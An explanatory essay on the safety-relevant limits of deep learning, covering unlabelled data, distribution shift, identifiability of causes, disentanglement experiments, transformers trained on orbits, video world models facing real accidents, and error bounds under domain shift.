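# Deep learning without labels and outside its training data: limits and safety consequences

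## Learning with and without labels, and what counts as out of distribution

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that can tell a cyclist from a lamp post, engineers collect pictures of both and let the program adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit the pictures, rather than writing the rules themselves. Chatbots, image search and driverless cars all use this method. Two of its limits matter for safety. Examples without answers often leave unclear what a system should learn, and a system that does well on its examples can still behave badly in situations that were rare or absent in those examples.

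### How a network learns

The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say), pass through layers of simulated neurons, and come out as other numbers, such as a score for each possible answer. Every connection between neurons has a strength, and learning consists in changing those strengths, as Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, describe it. To steer the changes, engineers choose a loss: a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the wanted output into one number, lower when the output is better. Calculus then gives, for each strength, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The computer makes all the small changes at once, takes the next batch of examples and repeats, often millions of times. This is gradient descent. With θ for all the strengths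 together, f for the network, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round is

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ), where L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Only the n examples in the batch enter the formula, so a situation that resembles none of them does not affect the final strengths.

The kinds of learning differ in where the desired output y comes from. In supervised learning, people supply it. For example, a team labels 100,000 dashcam pictures "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "clear road", and the network learns to reproduce the labels. In unsupervised learning, the pictures have no labels. A clustering program might sort them into ten groups of similar pictures, but these groups might separate sunny scenes from rainy ones rather than pedestrians from cyclists. In self-supervised learning, the computer hides part of each example and the network predicts it from the rest, so y comes from the data itself.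 For text, the hidden part is usually the next word. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) gives the aim as maximising the sum of log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the training text. This is equivalent to minimising a loss of −log p summed over the words, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If the text is "the bus stopped at the red light", the loss at "light" is about 0.1 if the network gave that word a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

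Xiao and Zhu list self-supervised learning as a separate approach, but many writers count it as a type of unsupervised learning because no person labels the data. The broader definition of unsupervised learning is more useful, since the same doubts about unlabelled data apply to both approaches.

Today's language models begin with unsupervised learning, so those doubts cannot mean that it fails. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the usual order. A model first goes through a massive stage of next-word prediction, in which it acquires its knowledge of language, many facts and the beginnings of reasoning. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. Xiao and Zhu put fine-tuning sets at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, sometimes fewer, compared with billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words)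 for the first stage. They regard fine-tuning as mostly activating abilities that the model already has.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that learning to predict text does not determine which text a model should give a user. The web contains both sound medical advice and quackery, and a good predictor has to be able to continue both. The next-word loss does not indicate which one a patient should get, so someone has to supply that information separately.

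### The same-distribution assumption

Suppose a network classifies road scenes, where x is a camera picture and y is its correct label. The training examples are drawn from a distribution P, called the training distribution, where P(x, y) is the probability of encountering picture x with label y. Textbook theory assumes that every picture the network receives in use is another independent draw from the same P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls this assumption a contract, and safety engineers call it the closed-world assumption. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) compares it to a student being "tested only on types of problems that were covered in class".

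The contract buys a good deal. A theorem from the 1980s, which Aaronson and colleagues restate, concerns a family of candidate rules that includes the true one. Let d be the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If the number of examples m is at least

(C · d / ε) · log(1 / (δε)),

for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the family that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction ε of new draws. Modern networks strain even this result, because their d is far too large for the bound to explain why they work as well as they do. But the larger gap is in the words "new draws", which mean new draws from P. If the pictures in use come from another distribution Q, Zhao writes the expected loss there as the expected loss under P plus a remainder, the price of the change. The theorem bounds the first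 part. About the remainder it has nothing to offer.

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. P(x, y) factors both as P(x)P(y|x) and as P(y)P(x|y), and the standard names for shifts are based on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A common example is a vision system that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the distribution of pictures has changed. This example appears in both *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). Hodge and colleagues also list other causes, such as a blurred camera, a degraded sensor mounting that vibrates, more fog than the designers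 allowed for, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. The right answer for a given picture can change even though the people look the same. Suppose pedestrians appear in 2 per cent of pictures at home and 10 per cent abroad, and a vague shape is four times as likely in a picture with a pedestrian as in one without. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the shape is a person is about 8 per cent at home and 31 per cent abroad, so a network that learned the first figure will brake too seldom abroad. The difficulty disappears only where the picture settles the label beyond doubt. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, points out that both kinds of shift can hold at once in that case.

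Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct label. This happens when the definition of a label changes. If a regulator reclassifies electric scooter riders from pedestrians to vehicles, the streets look the same, but some labels in the existing training set become wrong.

These names are less firm than the formulas suggest. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that did not exist in training, which is a much harder problem than a change in how often familiar classes appear. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking that the supposedly stable part is stable. The change from day to night is a textbook case of covariate shift, but only approximately, because P(y|x) can change too. An almost black frame at noon probably means a tunnel or a covered lens, while the same frame at midnight may be an unlit street with someone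 crossing it.

### Seen often, seen rarely, never seen

A shift is a fact about a whole population of pictures. For any single picture it matters more how often training contained anything like it, and here a traffic-sign detector that Hodge and colleagues describe is a better guide. Some signs fill the training set. A rare sign may appear in only a handful of images, so that the network never properly learns it. A Chinese sign, for a car that its makers developed for the European market, does not appear at all. (The survey adds that a network can also miss a well-covered sign because of the settings its engineers chose for training, so plentiful data are no guarantee either.)

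It is less clear whether the rare sign is out of distribution. Hodge and colleagues count it as out of distribution with respect to the model. In the stricter sense it is in-distribution, because P gives it a small probability, and so the training set contains a few copies. Sinha and colleagues similarly note that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when nothing has shifted. The strict sense is useful because the remedies differ. More driving on European roads will slowly add examples of the rare sign but will almost never add the Chinese one. Rare kinds of input, which engineers call the long tail, are also numerous enough to make up a meaningful share of inputs together. Some kinds that P allows will be missing from any finite training set, and their combined probability is called the missing mass.

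A network's error rate can rise sharply when a rare kind of input becomes common. If one training picture in 500 shows a street at night, and a car's network gets half of those wrong and everything else right, its error rate is one in a thousand. If the car then drives only at night, the error rate rises to one in two, though the network hasn't changed. Aaronson and colleagues measure such shifts with a ratio ρ, the probability of an event in training divided by its probability in use. They take the lowest ratio among events common enough in use to matter. In the night example ρ is 1/500, provided the night pictures in training are typical of those in use. The old theorem still holds if ερ replaces ε, so the required number of examples grows about 500-fold, plus a little for the logarithm. At ρ = 0 the bound becomes infinite. Aaronson and colleagues concede that this happens in most of the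 cases people care about in practice, where use brings up inputs that training never contained.

A classifier still produces an answer on such inputs. Its final step usually divides 100 per cent among the categories it has, with no share for "none of these", and one category can come out near 100 by accident. According to Sinha and colleagues, classifiers are often confidently wrong in this way. This matters for safety because a system needs some sign of doubt to know when to brake, call a human or decline to answer, and a confident error gives none. Language models have the same fault. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) mentions systems that confidently put non-existent information into a medical summary.

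### When the training data are much of the web

Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. This did little harm in the 2010s, when the standard photo collection was ImageNet. Its pictures were curated, so researchers could create unfamiliar inputs by blurring them or adding noise, as the benchmark ImageNet-C did. Then developers began to train on hundreds of millions of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. If a web-trained model copes well with blur, we therefore can't tell from its score alone whether it is robust or simply learned from many blurred photographs.

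Zhao writes the training distribution of a large model as a mixture of very many sources, α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M. Outsiders usually know neither the sources nor the weights, which makes it hard for them to tell what is out of distribution. For a chatbot, the distribution in use includes the prompt format, the available tools and how someone scores the answer, as well as the questions, so a familiar question can arrive in an unfamiliar setting.

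Researchers have found several ways round this, none of them fully satisfactory. Li and colleagues made six distortions so artificial that the web should contain few examples of them, including photographs rebuilt as mosaics of other small pictures and photographs broken up into bent vertical lines. Besides the search, they offered two checks. Models did much worse on the new images than on ImageNet-C, and a standard measure of distance between image collections put the new images about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The distance is better evidence because difficulty is a weak sign of novelty, especially when the team had tuned the distortions to be difficult, up to a top level at which either people or a reference model could only guess. Even so, the best of the 58 vision models in the main comparison matched or beat the best of 19 human observers. "Out of distribution"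 describes where an input comes from, and a model will not necessarily fail on such an input.

A second approach is to measure overlap directly. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, compares its test material with the training corpora of open-source models. It estimates, at 95 per cent confidence, that the overlap in meaning is no more than 5 per cent for at least 90 per cent of those models. This is about as close to the strict definition as anyone gets with large models, but it cannot be done for closed models because their makers do not publish their training corpora.

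When researchers cannot inspect a model's training data, they can test it on text that appeared after the data were collected. Developers typically disclose the date at which their training data end, and researchers collect text published later. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, describes this practice and its drawback, which is that the next model's training data may include the test. Later text may also be very similar to the training data, as next Saturday's football report will be to thousands of earlier ones.

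The cleanest method is to train a small model from scratch instead of using a large one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did this with a language model trained letter by letter on TinyStories, a corpus of stories generated by GPT-4. It then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, and varied the share to control the size of the shift. The corpus should contain essentially no spelling mistakes, so the typos were almost entirely new to the model. The paper also treats jailbreak prompts, wordings that get a chatbot past its safeguards, as out of distribution, but this is a judgement, because nobody controlled the chatbot's training set to exclude them.

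## What unlabelled data leave undetermined

A network with an unlimited supply of unlabelled photographs can at best learn how often each picture occurs. That is enough to generate convincing new photographs, but people usually also want the network to find what produced the pictures, such as where an object stood, how large it was and where the light came from. If two different accounts of those causes would produce the same photographs equally often, more photographs cannot show which account is correct.

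Each setting θ of a model's parameters implies a distribution P_θ over the data, and statisticians call the model identifiable if different settings always imply different distributions. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives this definition and includes a coin among its examples. An ordinary coin has one unknown, the chance of heads, which can be estimated from enough tosses. Now suppose the "coin" is a program that draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69 per cent heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. With a billion tosses, we could estimate the 69 per cent very precisely but still not determine which of the two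 settings produced it.

### One set of pictures, two sets of causes

Suppose a computer renders pictures of a ball from two hidden numbers, z₁ for the ball's position and z₂ for its size. It draws both independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they have the density

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin and is therefore the same in every direction. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and define

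w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new numbers have the same density, so they are also two independent standard Gaussians. A second computer could draw w₁ and w₂, rotate them back and render the same pictures just as often. Position and size are separate causes on the first computer, but each cause on the second is a blend of the two. A ball with z = (1, 1) has w = (1.41, 0). If the ball moves but keeps its size, so that z = (2, 1), both of the second computer's numbers change, giving w = (2.12, −0.71).

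Most people would say the first computer's account is the sensible one. They would be relying on what they already believe about balls, because the pictures fit both accounts equally well.

Statisticians have known this "factor rotation" problem for decades. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it does not require the unusual symmetry of the Gaussian. For any number d > 1 of independent causes, with density p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d), there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and j. The last condition means that every new cause depends on every old one. One can build such an f by stretching each cause until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

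Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one true cause changes only one of the representation's numbers. By the theorem, any representation that is disentangled with respect to z is thoroughly entangled with respect to f(z), and pictures alone do not determine which of the two produced them. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues stress that even infinite data would not help. With labels, by contrast, even a crude method such as copying the labels of the most similar examples approaches the best possible answer as the number of examples grows.

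The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real-world data are not arbitrary. A network also has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations over others. If that bias suits the way real pictures arise, the network may still find position and size. The theorem shows only that the data alone are not enough. One has to measure how well the biases of actual networks suit actual pictures.

### Twelve thousand models

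Locatello and colleagues measured it for six methods that were then the state of the art. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that squeezes each picture into a few numbers (ten, in this study) and then rebuilds the picture from them. Each method adds its own penalty to the loss, intended to make the ten numbers separate the causes. The seven data sets contained simple images with known causes, including toy cars and small shapes, in one case in front of patches of Munch's *The Scream*. Six methods, six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds make 12,600 models. (A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values.)

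The researchers scored every model with six measures of disentanglement, which do require knowing the true causes. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the random seed. A run with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed. This is roughly what one would expect if the data do not determine the true causes, since a seed contains no information about the cars or shapes in the images.

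Luck would matter less if engineers could recognise the good runs. They can do this with labels, but the researchers found no reliable way to do it without them. Quantities that are available during training, such as how accurately the network rebuilds the pictures, showed no clear relation to the scores. The researchers also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen on one labelled data set would work on another, using randomly picked models for comparison. When the data set and the measure stayed the same, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random pick in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure also changed. Because ties count as successes, the last figure is barely better than chance.

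The penalties made the ten numbers less correlated in the version that the network samples during training, as intended. But users of these models normally take the average version, where stronger penalties mostly made the numbers more correlated, so training reduced the loss without producing what its designers wanted.

The practical importance of this is less clear. Better-disentangled models did not reliably need fewer labels for later tasks, so failing to obtain one may do little harm. Locatello and colleagues are cautious about that result because few of their models were well disentangled. The images also came from toy data sets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions, but with the same kind of network.

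### What extra information restores

The impossibility theorem applies to isolated pictures, each drawn independently from P(x). Real data usually include additional information. In the ball example, each picture might have a time stamp, and the ball's position might vary more in the mornings, so that z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. In the morning pictures, w₁ and w₂ would then each have variance 2.5, and their covariance would be −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The rotated causes would no longer be independent, so requiring independent causes at every hour would rule them out and leave position and size.

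A rotation is the easiest ambiguity to remove. If the causes are not Gaussian and the data mix them linearly, this requires no time stamps, because a sum of independent quantities is closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Independent component analysis (ICA) therefore recovers the causes by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the data. Engineers use it to separate signals that several sensors have recorded in different mixtures. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that non-Gaussian data can also reveal which of two variables drives the other. If both variables are Gaussian and standardised, the equations x₂ = b·x₁ + e₂ and x₁ = b·x₂ + e₁ fit equally well, so the data alone do not reveal the direction of the effect.

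Arbitrary nonlinear mixing brings the ambiguity back, and a construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows why. Children's growth charts use the same idea when they convert a child's height into a percentile among children of the same age. At every age the percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so age and percentile are independent, and together they determine the child's height. But one could also start with height and convert age into a percentile among children of the same height. That gives another pair of independent possible causes for the same data, so independence can't be used to choose between the two pairs.

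Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved that one extra observed variable, u, can choose. It might be the time, the previous frame of a video, a class label, or the sound that accompanies a picture. The n causes s₁, …, sₙ must be independent of one another once u is fixed, so that

log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + … + qₙ(sₙ, u).

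The researchers then train a network to tell genuine pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. To do this well, the network must learn how u affects the causes. By the theorem, if at least 2n + 1 values of u (five for two causes) affect the causes in sufficiently different ways, then with unlimited data the network's features match the original causes. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes, in restating this line of results, that each feature may still be a stretched version of its cause and that the features come in no particular order.

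Nobody labels anything in this procedure if u is the time or the soundtrack, so it is a form of self-supervised learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues argue that their theorem explains why some existing methods of matching pictures to sounds can find underlying causes. They also concede that the requirement on u is the one assumption that they cannot call weak or natural. It rules out, for instance, Gaussian causes for which u changes only the mean and the variance. (The time stamps worked for the ball because only a rotation was in doubt.)

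Other results do not need u but make different assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves identifiability when the pattern of which causes affect which observed variables is sparse enough, which also removes the rotation problem for Gaussian causes. Photographs may not meet that condition, since an object's position and size affect many of the same pixels. Locatello and colleagues suggest using a few labels, or pairs and groups of related examples, as practical remedies. A few labels seem hard to avoid, because even perfectly recovered causes are unnamed, and someone has to find out which number represents position.

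### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Much of the optimism about large models rests on the hope that a network cannot predict a process very accurately without learning the laws behind it. The history of astronomy both supports this hope and gives reason for caution. Kepler predicted the planets accurately by fitting ellipses to their paths, without knowing the law behind them. Newton's later law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets.

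Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of the two a network would resemble. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in these sequences. The transformer had 109 million connection strengths. Its predictions on held-out sequences accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

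The researchers tested what the network had learned from the orbits using a method they call an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a little new data. They used many small artificial data sets in which the output depended only on the true state of the system, here the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on each data set and compared its predictions on other inputs. If the network sorted orbits by their physical state, two orbits in nearly the same state should have received similar predictions every time. The network often gave different predictions for orbits in very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

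In a second, more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. When they gave the true state to a comparison model, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

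Missing information may explain part of this failure. A planet's own mass almost cancels out of its motion, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path. The positions in the training data therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, and no network could learn from them how the force depends on it. But the data did include the distance from the sun, which three of the five formulas leave out.

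The board game Othello gives a better idea of what such networks learn. Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on lists of moves, and the next move each network rated most likely was legal about 90 per cent of the time or more. They then fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Predicting the next move requires knowing only what affects which moves are legal, and the network seems to have learned roughly that much. On the probe, the transformer trained on Othello games was worse at telling different boards apart than one that started from random values (0.62 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

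Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, random at the start. Neighbouring bins were therefore at first as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network had to learn the layout of space from the orbits. Liu and colleagues searched the released network for a direction along which the bins lined up in the right order, and the best they found had an R² of about 0.86. When they translated a circular orbit into the network's numbers, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The law of gravity depends on distance, and the network could not get usable distances without a usable map of space.

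In a smaller experiment with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

If the number of bins doubles, the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map unnecessary. But small errors then build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, this version predicted better than the one with bins at every size of training set.

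It still did not learn forces. With a window of 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse were almost perfectly readable from the network's internal activity (R² of about 0.998), and the force less so (about 0.9). The network had become a Kepler. When the researchers cut the window to the last two positions, the figures reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason lies in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

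r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

where r is the position and a the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms simply continue the motion in a straight line. With only two positions to go on, a network has to work out the acceleration to do any better than that. With 100 it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

So a general-purpose transformer can arrive at something like Newton's account without a built-in formula for gravity, which is an important correction to the earlier result. But the researchers who chose the two-position window already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. The long window also predicted better, so an engineer selecting models by prediction error, the only criterion that unlabelled orbits provide, would have chosen the Keplerian model. The task was also easier, because every orbit had the same central mass. Reading the force out of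 a network is a weaker test than the probe of Vafa and colleagues, which checks whether the network relies on such a quantity when it learns something new.

### From simulated balls to real accidents

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, which a robot or a planning program can use to simulate actions before taking them. OpenAI's release of the video generator Sora started a debate about whether such generators count as world models, according to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

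In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls, so they knew exactly what the training set contained. Each generator received the first three frames of a clip and had to continue the motion. For a ball rolling at a constant speed within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training clips had a velocity error of 0.012, hardly more than the measurement error of 0.010. For balls with sizes and speeds outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. For a mid-sized model, it fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the training set grew from 30,000 clips to 3 million.

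Models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. The researchers built scenes from four of eight types of object, which allows 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. When a model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67 per cent of its clips of unseen combinations to be physically implausible. The figure fell to 18 per cent with 30 training combinations and 10 per cent with 60. The number of training clips also grew tenfold, but variety is the likelier explanation for the improvement because the failure rate on familiar combinations hardly moved (from 3 to 2 per cent). Gaps in the training data also did little harm when there was data on all sides of them, at least in the collision test.

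The generators made odd mistakes outside their training range. One had learned only from fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. Given a slow ball, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Another had learned from clips of red balls and blue squares. It turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 tests. Every training clip had fitted both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that blue objects are square. The rules give different predictions for a blue ball, and the generator's inductive bias favoured colour. Labelled data leave ambiguities of this kind too. Kang and colleagues conclude that their generators imitated the most similar training clip instead of applying a general law.

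These were small models from 2024, whereas current generators have learned from enormous amounts of real video. In *Dreaming in Distribution* (November 2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues collected 1,487 clips of real mishaps, mostly everyday accidents such as falls, plus some cooking errors. They cut each clip at the moment the accident became unavoidable and had a generator continue it. For part of the collection, reviewers compared the continuations from four generators with what had really happened. Without further help, the generators produced the actual event in only 6.8 to 14.0 per cent of the clips that the reviewers could decide. The continuations tended to return the scene to routine. In one, a person at a table carries on as before, although the real person fell over backwards.

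The researchers then added a warning to the prompt, written by a separate language model that can interpret video and had seen only the frames before the cut. With the warning, the best generator, Wan-2.7, produced the right event in 62.2 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 46 to 78), and the other three did so in 9.3 to 19.4 per cent. The frames evidently held enough clues for a useful warning, but the generators made little use of them on their own.

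There are reasons for caution about the low figures. One of the generators, Cosmos3-Super, bases its continuation on only the last fifth of a second before the cut, which is very little footage from which to predict a stumble. Every clip in the collection ends in a mishap, so a warning could never be a false alarm, whereas in ordinary life it is nearly always more accurate to predict that things will carry on as usual. The results for the full collection also depend on an automated judge that agreed poorly with people, scoring Wan-2.7 at 13.2 per cent when human reviewers scored it at 62.2. Peddi and colleagues use the automated judge only to rank methods.

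The paper calls these accidents out of distribution, but it acknowledges using the term to mean departures from everyday routine, since its authors do not know what the generators trained on. People post many videos of falls and spills, so most of these clips probably resemble rare cases in the training data, its long tail, and are not strictly outside it. That makes the result more worrying for anyone who hopes that a large volume of video will be enough to handle rare events. Zidan and colleagues list driving and robotics among the main uses for world models, and a simulator that turns falls back into walking would give a car little practice with the most important situations.

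### Models trained on everything at once

The experiments with orbits and balls each used a single kind of data. This kept them clean but made them unlike the training of a large current model, which combines trajectories with physics textbooks, pictures with captions, and video with sound. Captions and sound can serve as the extra variable u, so the impossibility theorem as stated does not apply to such a model. The model may still fail to find the right causes, because the extra variable has to affect them in enough different ways, and this is hard to check for web data without already knowing the causes.

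The orbit experiments undermine the inference from accurate prediction to an understanding of the mechanism. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits almost perfectly but had not learned a coherent concept of force. Accurate prediction of patients' records or traffic is no better evidence that a model has learned what makes patients ill or drivers brake. The experiments do not show that a chatbot lacks Newton's law, which appears many times in its training text and which it can write a program to apply.

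Mixed training also makes success harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a falling apple. The generator may have captured the physics of the scene, or it may only be following a prompt that includes the fall. The accident clips show how large the effect of a prompt can be. For safety this is partly encouraging, because a language model and a generator together can handle scenes that the generator gets wrong alone. But a demonstration with a helpful prompt is weak evidence of what the generator will do without one.

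Researchers can find out which account of the world a model has learned only by testing it on cases where the candidate accounts lead to different predictions. Kang and colleagues could construct such a case, the blue ball, because they knew every clip in the training set. Outsiders cannot do the same for a model trained on undisclosed web data.

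## Why fitting the training data does not fix behaviour elsewhere

Labels remove part of the ambiguity in unlabelled data by giving the right answer for every training example, but they do not give it for any other input. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate this gap with a network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. By coincidence, the top-left pixel is red in every training photo. The network does extremely well, but fitting those photos does not determine how it will classify a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

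Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The engineers wanted the network to learn x. It may instead have learned x ⊕ y, the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules give the same answers when y is 0, but when y is 1, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. More photos with a red pixel would not rule out the XOR rule, and a network can represent both rules about equally easily.

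No one seriously expects a real network to fail like this, but it is hard to say why it won't, since both rules fit the training data perfectly. Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Grue seems needlessly complicated because its definition includes a date, but Goodman argued that this depends on the language one starts with. Define "bleen" as blue until 2030 and green thereafter. People who grew up with grue and bleen as their basic words would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so green would seem complicated to them. A network's inductive bias plays the role of the language, and only experiments can show which rules it favours.

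### Bounding the error on a new distribution

The classic theorem for the same-distribution case shows that enough examples eliminate every rule in the family that errs too often on the training distribution P. For instance, a rule that errs on 1 per cent of draws from P has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of making no mistakes on 1,000 examples. But the XOR rule has zero error under P, so no number of examples from P will eliminate it.

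Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended the theory to a second distribution Q by measuring how far it is from P. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new one. Apart from a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the error of a filter h for the new user satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ.

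The joint error λ is the smallest sum of the two errors, err_P + err_Q, that any single rule in the family achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the family works well for both the old users and the new user, and training on one is little use for the other. Any two rules in the family disagree on some fraction of the old users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules, so ½ · d(P, Q) lies between 0 and 1.

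To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. The error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. Their disagreement rate in use is at most their disagreement rate in training plus ½ · d(P, Q). In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If the filter errs on 2 per cent of the old email, λ is 3 per cent and the largest gap is 10 percentage points, the filter's error on the new user's email is at most 2 + 3 + 10 = 15 per cent.

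Estimating the divergence requires no labels from the new user, only a classifier trained to tell old emails from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. But a flexible classifier can often tell two sources apart perfectly. The divergence term is then 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent. In the cats and dogs example, the rules x and x ⊕ y never disagree on red-pixel photos and always disagree on yellow-pixel ones, so the divergence term is 1 and the bound is useless even for a network that learned x and makes no mistakes. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, call such bounds "typically vacuous in practice".

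Their own bound compares the network someone wants to use with a single other rule, instead of considering the worst pair of rules. A program searches for this rule, a simple "critic" that agrees with the network on the training data and disagrees with it as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new distribution. The critic's gap is how much more it disagrees with the network on the new data than on the training data. If the gap for the true labels is no larger, the network's error on the new distribution is at most its training error plus the critic's gap, plus a small allowance for sample size. In tests on many image collections, the bound was almost always valid, and it remained informative even when accuracy had fallen by as much as 70 per cent.

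However, if the search misses the worst critic, the bound is too low, which could lead someone to judge an unsafe system safe to use. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used in the search can miss the worst critic even with unlimited data. A corrected loss found a larger gap in almost 80 per cent of the scenarios they tested.

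Another response is to train the network on features that look alike in both distributions, which directly reduces the divergence. Zhao warns that this can also raise λ, and that it cannot create labels where the training data have none.

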